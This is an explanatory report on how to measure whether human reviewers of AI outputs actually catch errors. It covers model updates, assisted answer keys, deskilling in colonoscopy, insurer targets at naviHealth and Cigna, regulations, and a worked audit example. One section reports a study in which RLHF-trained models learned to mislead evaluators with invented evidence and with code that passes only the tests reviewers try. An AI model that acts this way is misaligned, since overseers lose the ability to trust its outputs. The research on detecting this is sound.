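Reviewers learn where a model tends to fail and look more closely there. An update can therefore do harm if it moves the errors, even if it reduces their number. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but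 makes its errors on elderly patients, whose predictions the doctor no longer checks.

They measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Here are two possible updates to a model that got 900 of 1,000 reference cases right:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Old errors that remain | 50 | 10 |
| New errors | 0 | 40 |
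| **Total errors** | **50** | **50** |
| Compatibility | 100% | 95.6% |

The updates are equally accurate, but reviewers used to the old version are more likely to miss Update B's errors. The score can be misleading. Bansal and colleagues write that it is 0 if all the errors are new, but by their formula an update whose 50 errors are all new would score 94%. The number of new errors is easier to interpret.

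They tested the effect in an online game where workers decided whether objects were defective. A worker could accept the answer of an AI called Marvin, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose a perfect calculation that earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which kinds of object it got wrong.

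Halfway through the 150 rounds, the accuracy of the AI, Marvin, rose to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors, but if it did, they did worse than workers who had received no update. The pay explains how a more accurate AI could lead to worse results. Someone who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong could earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, but accepting one wrong answer out of habit cancelled that gain for 80 objects.

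Players saw the result of every decision immediately, so they could relearn Marvin's weaknesses. Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback and would probably take longer.

Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. The second model was better in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. An update to a mature product should change less than an update to a model trained on only 200 examples. They propose adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old model got right. Up to a point, this improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, who may rely on the model for different kinds of cases.

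### When reviewed outputs become the answer key

Reviewers saw the model's answers before giving their own, so their final answers may be a poor reference set, even though the team already has them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), which Tallam cites, reports an experiment that shows how much this can matter.

The study asked 410 crowdworkers to assign themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some people saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and others saw none. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them.

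The suggestions didn't save time. People averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although those with suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness. People with suggestions did feel more confident.

Schroeder and colleagues then computed each model's F1 score against both sets of labels. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 when the labels match perfectly. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama went from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same each time, so the whole increase came from the change in labels. A team that scored version 1 against independent labels and version 2 against assisted ones could mistake such an increase for learning.

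The assisted labels differed enough from the unassisted ones to affect conclusions about the conversations. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 excerpts according to the unassisted majority and in 19 according to people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, because the themes were a matter of judgment, unassisted workers often disagreed, and some suggestions may have been improvements. Experts might also follow suggestions less. A second AI model wouldn't have been an independent check, because GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people.

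A contaminated answer key can also hide real learning. Suppose Team A uses its 1,000 reviewed outputs from version 1 as the key. The key is wrong in 58 cases, 40 because of missed errors and 18 because of false corrections. Version 2 halves every kind of error and adds no new ones.

| Errors counted | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught errors that the version makes | 60 | 30 |
| Missed errors that it has fixed, marked wrong by the key | 0 | 20 |
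| Right answers that reviewers had falsely corrected | 18 | 18 |
| **Apparent errors** | **78** | **68** |
| **Real errors** | **100** | **50** |

The apparent error rate falls by one percentage point, although the real one falls by five. A version that reproduced the reference answers exactly would get a perfect score and still be wrong in 58 cases. To avoid this, people should write the reference answers before they see any version's output.

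### Training a model to win approval

The problem gets worse if the developer trains the model on approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

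The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then hired people to judge outputs from before and after the training, giving them 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. Evaluators saw each question only once and didn't know which version of the model had produced the output.

Approval rose by 6 and 9 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14 points in programming, while correctness barely improved. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of errors that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35% in one version and from 53% to 30% in the other. In programming it fell by 18 points. A company that ran this blind comparison and looked only at override rates would have concluded that training had improved the model, so even a well-designed mixed queue needs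 an audit of what reviewers approved.

After training, the reading model gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers. In the programming task, evaluators usually tested programs with two or three simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators were likely to try. Training on a review team's approvals could have a similar effect if reviewers always make the same few checks.

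These were small Llama 2-generation models with 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. Evaluators also had little time, and longer review might have exposed more of the errors.

### Fewer interventions per session

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more encouraging figures on the company's staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

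The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell because users were inattentive, but the two figures don't measure the same work. The intervention figure is an average per session, while the success rate covers only the most difficult category of task. Claude also decided which tasks were difficult and whether they had succeeded. If it judged success partly by whether the user complained, fewer interventions would raise the success rate even if the work was no better.

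The users and their tasks may have changed too. Staff may now approve more actions automatically, as experienced users do, or write clearer instructions. Harder tasks can also reduce human involvement. On Anthropic's public service for developers, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. At those rates, raising the share of complex tasks from 20% to 60% would lower involvement from 83% to 75%, even if the model stayed the same.

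These causes are also hard to separate in another of Anthropic's measures, the length of Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work. The top 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only reason. From mid-January they became somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled and new users supervise differently.

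To attribute the fall in interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 to the model, Anthropic would need to assign the August and December versions to users at random, hide which version each user had, and give both versions the same kinds of task. Automatic tests or people who don't know the version should judge success. Auditors would also have to check sessions without interventions for errors that the user should have stopped. Anthropic should count corrections separately from interruptions unrelated to errors.

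### Whether reviewers gain or lose skill

Reviewers also change as they work with AI. They may learn from its suggestions, or they may lose the skill they need when the AI is wrong or unavailable. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the AI was on some days and off others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate for colonoscopies done with the AI off was 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence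 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as a comparison of correction rates, because other things changed too. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop, but Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. A clinical AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

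Colonoscopies with the AI on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. The doctors may have lost skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

How valuable the AI appears depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unaided work from the same period, but 3.1 points lower than in unaided work before the AI was introduced. If the doctors did lose skill, a trial that compares AI-assisted and unaided work by the same people will overstate what the AI adds.

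In a letter published under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the result is not a reason to retreat from AI. They suggest that doctors may practise spotting growths less because they pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as viewing the whole bowel lining. In their view, this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need without AI. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

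A longer study in Japan found no loss. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system. It also wrongly says that the drop in Poland occurred especially among less experienced doctors.

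Critics have also questioned whether the detection rate is the right measure, since a colonoscopy counts as a success if it finds a single adenoma, however small. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and suggests that AI may distract them with trivial growths. Differences between the patients could also explain this, since the study matched them statistically instead of assigning them at random. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the data don't show that doctors began to miss more of the most dangerous ones. One alternative is to leave out the smallest growths. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among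 endoscopists* explains that Norway's national registry counts colonoscopies that find at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

The evidence for a loss of skill is mixed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss. AI may help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

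A review team can measure both kinds of performance by having people handle a small random share of cases without AI and auditing the results. This check works better for the team than for individuals, who each handle fewer cases. The Polish doctors averaged 42 colonoscopies each before they began using AI, so one doctor's detection rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a 6-point drop from chance.

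## Documented cases and official rules: when a review measure becomes a target

Managers can also spoil a review measure by holding staff to a target for it. A well-documented example comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that manages nursing and rehabilitation care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth is the largest American provider of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older people.

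### A limit on deviation at naviHealth

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe how NaviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need in a nursing facility. The program compared a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients, then gave an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. A case manager collected the medical records, ran the program, and either asked for more time or recommended ending payment. One of the company's physicians then made the final decision. The predicted stay is the output here, and letting a patient stay longer is an override.

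According to internal documents that STAT obtained, case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. The company applied the target to the combined days of all of a case manager's patients, so if the program allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay no more than 101 days under the 2023 target.

A 1% allowance is very small. One case manager had 27 patients on a recent morning, and the program predicted 17 days for one of them. If it had predicted 17 days for all 27, the total would have been 459 days and the allowance about 4.6 days. One patient who needed another week would have exceeded it, unless somebody else left early.

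The target would be hard to meet even if the program were right on average. Suppose patients' real needs vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 8 days. A case manager who gave all 27 patients exactly the time they needed would miss the 1% target about 46% of the time by chance. These differences largely cancel out across a company, so total deviation is a sensible way to check whether the program's predictions are too short or too long. Holding one employee to the same measure limits how many of the program's mistakes that person can correct.

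The 2023 target also included "short stays", which happen when patients choose to recover at home or quickly return to hospital. If a patient predicted to stay 17 days went back to hospital after three, that setback would improve the case manager's figure by freeing 14 days to use for other patients.

The figure also became less informative once staff had to meet it, as Goodhart's law predicts. If case managers keep stays close to the prediction, it will look accurate whether or not patients were ready to leave. The physician Ziad Obermeyer told STAT that past stays are a poor guide to medical need, since some patients leave because they can't afford to stay.

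### What the company disputes

UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors made all adverse decisions, based on Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors would look into the reasons if someone missed it.

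So the company doesn't deny that the target existed, but it disputes former employees' account that missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal, as they told STAT. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her both for missing performance goals that included length of stay and for filing documents late, so it's unclear from her case whether missing the target alone would have led to her dismissal.

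Physicians had the final say, but this was a limited safeguard because they depended partly on what case managers sent them. In 2021, after complaints that one physician kept overturning recommendations for more care, a supervisor told staff that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said that it was unaware of the complaint and that it trained physicians to read every document. It later rejected a claim that physicians almost always refused the admission requests it routed to them. It said it did not know its denial rates, though it had been tracking deviation from the program to within a percentage point.

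### Why few appeals prove little

A low number of appeals doesn't show that an insurer's refusals to pay are sound, though an insurer might cite it as evidence. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reports that 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

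| Per 1,000 refusals | Number |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 171 |
| Appealed and upheld | 9 |
| Never appealed | 820 |

The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 99%, if every one was wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but the appeals can't narrow the range, because people with strong cases or determined relatives are more likely to appeal. To narrow it, an insurer would have to give an independent physician a random sample of the 820 unappealed refusals, much as a review team audits its approvals.

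Fewer appeals can make bad decisions look better. If the appeal rate fell from 18% to 9% and nothing else changed, reversals would fall from 171 to about 86. According to Ross and Herman, NaviHealth's supervisors treated appeals as a performance problem, counting them for each case manager and asking staff to find out why patients had appealed. The company said it wanted to understand unresolved problems and was not trying to intimidate anyone.

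Reversals are also an imperfect measure of error. The insurers' association AHIP told Healthcare Dive that many refusals result from faulty paperwork, so an insurer may have been right both to refuse the original request and to approve the corrected one. The inspector general's investigators also said they can't tell from their data which refusals were inappropriate. But if paperwork accounts for the reversals, it must also explain why insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals for nursing facilities, compared with 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing-facility appeals and reversed 99.7% of them, which implies that the other insurers reversed about 92% of theirs.

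NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests. It refused 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. These figures concern admission, so they don't measure how accurately nH Predict estimated length of stay.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth makes a similar claim about nH Predict, which news reports have turned into a "90% error rate". The 90% is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered. The suit also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That figure is not naviHealth's own rate, but matches an analysis of 2021 denials by the health research organisation KFF, which Healthcare Dive cited when the suit began. If both numbers applied to naviHealth, the known errors would be 0.18% of its denials, and any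 other errors would be unknown.

Counting appeals also hides what happens to individual patients. A table of appeals would show a 67% success rate for Gloria Bent, who told STAT that she won two appeals over her husband's care in 2022, lost a third within days, and took him home with a fever.

### The lawsuit in 2026

The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims. The remaining two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims. In the parties' joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs say that staff had to follow nH Predict precisely, while UnitedHealth says the evidence will show that physicians made the decisions.

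The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the program works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgment. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations on care after hospital stays. Those records could help show how much the 1% target influenced the staff. The order does not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

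In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the same court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The plaintiffs want to represent other patients as a class, and the court has not yet ruled on their claims.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second average

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had signed off on refusals without opening patients' files. A system called PxDx checked whether the tests and treatments on a bill were among those Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. Doctors could then refuse payment for mismatched claims in batches. According to ProPublica, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

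Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures so that doctors get paid faster, and that the check comes after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. A denied claim can still leave the patient with the bill.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If opening a file and comparing it with the bill takes at least a minute, the doctors could have done this for at most 2% of the claims. A very low average time therefore limits how many claims can have been reviewed individually, provided that the recorded time includes all the time doctors spent.

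It doesn't show that the refusals were wrong. If the code check were right 99% of the time, 99% of the refusals would be right too, and the doctor's signature would have added nothing. Somebody would have to audit a sample of the refused claims to find out.

A long average review time is even weaker evidence of careful checking. A reviewer who approves nine outputs in 10 seconds each and leaves the tenth open over lunch for 28.5 minutes has an average of 3 minutes, the same as Team A, but a median of 10 seconds. If a manager sets a minimum average review time, reviewers could therefore meet it by leaving outputs open during breaks, without checking them more carefully.

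Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and others sued in Connecticut. Cigna denies wrongdoing. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the California plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members. The request does not concern whether Cigna broke the law.

### How far cases like these go

STAT's documents are good evidence that a company set a target for deviation from a program, and the former employees' accounts suggest how it affected their work. This evidence can't show how many organisations set such targets, because reporters learn about them from leaked documents and unhappy employees. Both are less likely to come from a company whose targets work well.

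The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes two similar cases in public services outside the United States. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits. Many sent them out without proper review, partly because of targets for the number of notices. Like the software company's goal of doubling its code changes, these targets rewarded volume. In Poland, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An override rate from those offices would mostly reflect the managers' instructions.

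### What official texts ask for

Rules on human review differ in whether an organisation must show that reviewers catch errors or only that a person was involved.

| Text | Status | Must anyone show that review works? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law, not yet in application | The system must allow effective oversight, but the article names no measure of reviewers' results |
| EDPS paper | Advice | It recommends regular outside audits of the review |
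| UK Information Commissioner's guidance | Guidance on binding law | Reviewers should be able to show that they assessed the output |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Binding law since July 2026 | No, but a medical director must review each denial |

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. Developers must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the organisation using a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A target like naviHealth's would be hard to reconcile with that authority if employees could lose their jobs for missing it.

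Article 15 of the Act requires developers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act does not require anyone to report a catch rate for the people overseeing it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes a change to the law, effective in July, that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

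The EDPS paper comes closest to asking for evidence of results. It defines oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and it recommends auditing how much reviewers depend on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether their organisation lets them disagree. It also suggests planting errors and having two people judge independently. But it sets no minimum catch rate and says it offers no legal interpretation.

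In one of the paper's examples, Spanish police followed a program's assessment of the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. As in the studies of knee MRIs and spine X-rays, the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much the program influenced the police. The paper suggests that auditors examine whether reviewers should record their own judgment first, which would help measure that influence. It also warns that sampling decisions after they take effect may come too late for the people concerned.

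UK data protection law puts extra safeguards on significant decisions made by machines without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI says that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat the decisions as fully automated. A high approval rate would not prove that reviewers failed to assess the outputs, but it would give the organisation a reason to keep better evidence. The guidance also tells organisations to record when people contest a decision and whether it changes, and to consider amending a system whose decisions often change. Like an insurer, an organisation that relied on these records alone would not know whether its unappealed decisions were right. The regulator put the guidance under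 review after Parliament changed the law in 2025.

Since January 2024, US rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The federal agency in charge told STAT that a predicted length of stay can't be the only reason for ending care and that a clinician must reassess the patient first.

Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, to use independent medical judgment, and not to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This appears to rule out signing batches of such denials unread. An insurer can document the individual review with a log of who opened which file and for how long, but that log can't show that the judgment was independent. To test independence, the insurer could add a few files with deliberately wrong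 recommendations and count how often the medical director rejects those recommendations.

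## Combining the measures: proposed schemes and a worked monthly report

Any one review measure can improve while the work gets worse, so an organisation has to read several together. Four proposals from 2026 suggest how. Ali and colleagues evaluate a whole AI workflow, including its reviewers, before a company relies on it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists conditions for effective oversight, each with an indicator. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose counting errors by when people discover them. Lijo offers a checklist for claims that AI saves time.

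| Proposal | What it measures | What it leaves out | Tried in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Six families of measures, including catch rate, false acceptance rate and review minutes | False corrections | At a bank, but without a catch rate |
| *Builder, Defender, Breaker* | Seven conditions, such as enough time and regular practice without AI | False corrections, cost | No |
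| Chan and colleagues | Share of outputs with errors and time until discovery, by severity and kind of review | Errors that nobody finds | No |
| Lijo | Time and final errors with and without AI | Why errors got through | On AI reviewers and published data only |

### What the four proposals add

Ali and colleagues group their measures into six families: faithfulness to sources, usefulness, effort saved, success on repeated runs, compliance with the rules, and whether reviewers catch errors. For each measure that counts towards the decision, the organisation agrees on a minimum and a target before anyone sees the results. Missing any one minimum is enough to reject the system, so speed can't make up for a poor catch rate. The scheme also treats the review design as part of the system, so cutting Team A's review from 3 minutes to 1 would call for a new evaluation.

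If the catch rate and the false acceptance rate are measured on the same planted errors, they always add up to 100%, so the second gives no new information. The false acceptance rate is useful if it comes from an audit of real errors. If the two rates then don't add up to 100%, that suggests the planted errors were easier or harder to catch than real ones. A reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on both measures.

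Writing down the limits in the bank pilot exposed two mistakes. One pair of thresholds was reversed, and one design had the model grade its own output. The scores are weak evidence because the pilot didn't record sample sizes. One model missed full approval because it scored exactly 80% and the target was above 80%, and nobody can tell whether that was a real shortfall.

Most of the indicators in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* show whether good review is possible. They include how the median review time compares with the time available, how often reviewers record a judgment before seeing the machine's answer, and how quickly staff can stop the system in a drill. A team could do well on all of these and still miss most errors, so its results on planted errors should carry more weight than the rest. The paper sets no limits for the indicators and reports no new experiment.

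Chan and colleagues' count requires a system that tracks which outputs came from AI and what happened to them, and they expect it to take more effort than their other oversight measures. A fair comparison between months counts only errors that surfaced within the same period after approval, such as 60 days, because errors from recent reviews have had less time to surface. Suppose half of all missed errors surface within a month of approval and the rest in the next. One month after Team A's faster reviews, the records would contain 37 of the 74 errors those reviews missed, and all 40 that the slower reviews missed a month earlier. The faster month would wrongly look slightly better.

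Lijo's ten-point checklist asks for measured times from both workflows, a blind audit of the finished work in both, the break-even cost of a missed error, and an analysis plan written in advance. It is better suited to deciding whether to adopt an AI tool than to monthly monitoring, since few teams will keep doing part of the work by hand. It also doesn't ask for a catch rate, so a team that finds more errors in its finished work would need other measures to learn whether the AI or the reviewers had got worse.

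### Reading measures in pairs

Four pairs cover most of the mistakes described so far.

| Change | Compare it with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review time falls | Catch rate | Errors may have become easier to find, or reviewers may be looking less carefully |
| Override rate falls | Audited model error rate | The AI may make fewer errors, or reviewers may miss more of them |
| Review coverage falls | Errors found later in reviewed and unreviewed outputs | The skipped outputs may be safe, or their errors may be going out unseen |
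| Correction rate falls from version to version | Error rate on a reference set | The model may have improved, or the cases or the reviewers may have changed |

The override rate can match the error rate even when reviewers miss most of the errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers override 100. They may have caught every error, but if they chose the 100 outputs at random, they would catch only about 10 errors and make about 90 false corrections. Auditing the overrides would show how many were correct.

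The pairs can show where a problem is but often don't show what caused it. *PinSieve* (2026), a paper on a production system that screens content for quality, describes grouping errors found in audits by cause, such as badly calibrated scores, content the model misperceived, and unclear policy. More careful reviewers would not help much with an unclear policy. Ahn likewise recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates, including the reasons reviewers gave for rejecting outputs.

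### A monthly report for Team A

Suppose Team A reviews 1,000 outputs a month, and its manager cuts review time from 3 minutes per output to 1 at the start of the second month. Each month the manager adds 50 planted errors, drawn at random from one pool so that the two months' sets are about equally hard. Auditors who don't know the reviewers' decisions check every override and 200 randomly chosen approvals.

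| | 3 minutes each | 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 50 hours | 17 hours |
| Override rate | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| **Planted errors caught** | **30 of 50 (60%)** | **13 of 50 (26%)** |
| 95% interval for the catch rate | 45% to 74% | 15% to 40% |
| Overridden outputs that were wrong | 60 of 78 | 26 of 44 |
| Wrong outputs among 200 audited approvals | 9 | 15 |
| Estimated model error rate | 10.1% | 9.8% |
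| **Estimated final error rate** | **5.9%** | **9.0%** |

The catch rate for planted errors fell by 34 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A manager who saw only hours and overrides would miss this decline and wrongly conclude that the AI had improved and needed less checking. A smaller test might not have ruled out chance. With 10 planted errors a month, catching 6 and then 3 would have given 95% intervals of 26% to 88% and 7% to 65%, which overlap.

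The audit shows that the model did not improve. The errors among the overrides, plus the scaled-up errors among the approvals, put its error rate at about 10% in both months. For the second month the lower limit is nearly 7%, well above the roughly 4% that the override rate would imply if reviewers still caught 60% of errors. On its own, though, the audit of approvals would not have proved that review got worse, because a rise from 9 errors to 15 in samples of 200 could be chance. (The estimated final error rates differ slightly from the true 5.8% and 9.2% for the same reason.)

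The decision depends on how much trouble a missed error causes. The team saved 33 hours but missed about 34 more errors. If each one takes two hours to deal with later, they add 68 hours of work, about twice the time saved. Even at the low end of the margin of error, 16 extra missed errors would add 32 hours and cancel nearly all of the saving. The manager should therefore go back to 3 minutes. Under the earlier checking model, a fourth minute would catch one more error for every 95 minutes of review. That is less than the two hours a missed error takes later, so the manager could test that too.

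For low-stakes outputs, the same report supports the opposite decision. If a missed error takes half an hour to fix, even 52 extra ones, the high end of the margin, would take 26 hours, which is less time than the faster review saves.

### What the measuring costs

If each audit takes 10 minutes, checking 44 overrides and 200 approvals takes about 41 hours, more than the faster review saved. A small team can't justify that every month. It could test reviewers with planted errors monthly and run the audit once or twice a year, or audit a few outputs each month and pool the results. Larger teams can justify audits more easily, because an audit's precision depends mainly on sample size. A team with 10,000 outputs a month could audit 200 overrides and 200 approvals in 67 hours, while the same cut in review time would save it 333 hours.

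Planted errors also take time to prepare. If writing and checking each one takes 15 minutes, 50 take 12.5 hours. The team can reuse some of them, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises keeping test cases secret and rotating them, since anyone who learns them can prepare for them. Adding 50 to a queue of 1,000 also raises the share of wrong outputs from 10% to 14%, which may make reviewers a little more alert than usual.

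A planted error can do harm if a reviewer approves it and the software then fails to hold it back. At 1 minute per output, Team A's reviewers approve 37 planted errors a month. If the software fails on 1% of those, about four a year will reach a customer or patient. Building the tests from copies of closed cases, with no live address attached, greatly reduces this danger. For something like a drug dose, a separate practice queue may be better, even though reviewers will know it is a test.

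Managers may also want each reviewer's score. If ten reviewers share the 50 planted errors, each sees five. Suppose all ten are equally good and catch 60% on average. The chance that at least one of them catches only one error or none is still about 60%. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer each month would mostly be punishing bad luck. Even after a year, when each reviewer has seen 60 planted errors, an individual catch rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

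One argument for letting managers see individual scores anyway is that a team average can hide a reviewer who misses nearly everything, and customers bear the consequences. A reasonable compromise is to give reviewers their own results and managers the team's totals, with a trainer following up when someone's results stay low for several months. If scores affect pay or jobs, reviewers have a reason to hunt for the test cases. Chan and colleagues warn that software for tracking how researchers spend their time also raises privacy concerns, and suggest reporting averages and medians across all staff. They note that such records don't capture mental effort, which may rise even as the minutes fall.

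### Why fixed limits cause the same trouble

If a manager responded to a report like Team A's by setting a minimum review time or a target range for overrides, reviewers could meet either target without reviewing carefully. They can reach a minimum time by leaving outputs open, as in the earlier example of the long lunch. A minimum also makes careful reviewers spend extra time on outputs that need only a glance.

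A target range for overrides is worse. If the manager requires an override rate of 6% to 9%, the reviewers who spend 1 minute on each output could get back into range by rewording 34 correct outputs. This would raise their rate from 4.4% to 7.8% without catching any more errors. Some might do this even without a target, to look diligent. If every rewording made a correct output wrong, the final error rate would rise from 9.2% to 12.6%.

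The range would also penalize good reviewers when the AI improves. If the model's error rate halves to 5% and the reviewers work exactly as before, their override rate falls to 4.9%, below the minimum. They would have to make unnecessary corrections to stay within the range.

A minimum catch rate on planted errors is harder to fake, but reviewers could reach it by overriding on weaker suspicion, which would add false corrections. Limits work better as a reason to investigate. For example, an override rate outside its usual range could trigger an audit, with no consequences until the audit is done. This only helps if staff believe they won't face consequences before then.

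### Reviewing fewer outputs more fully

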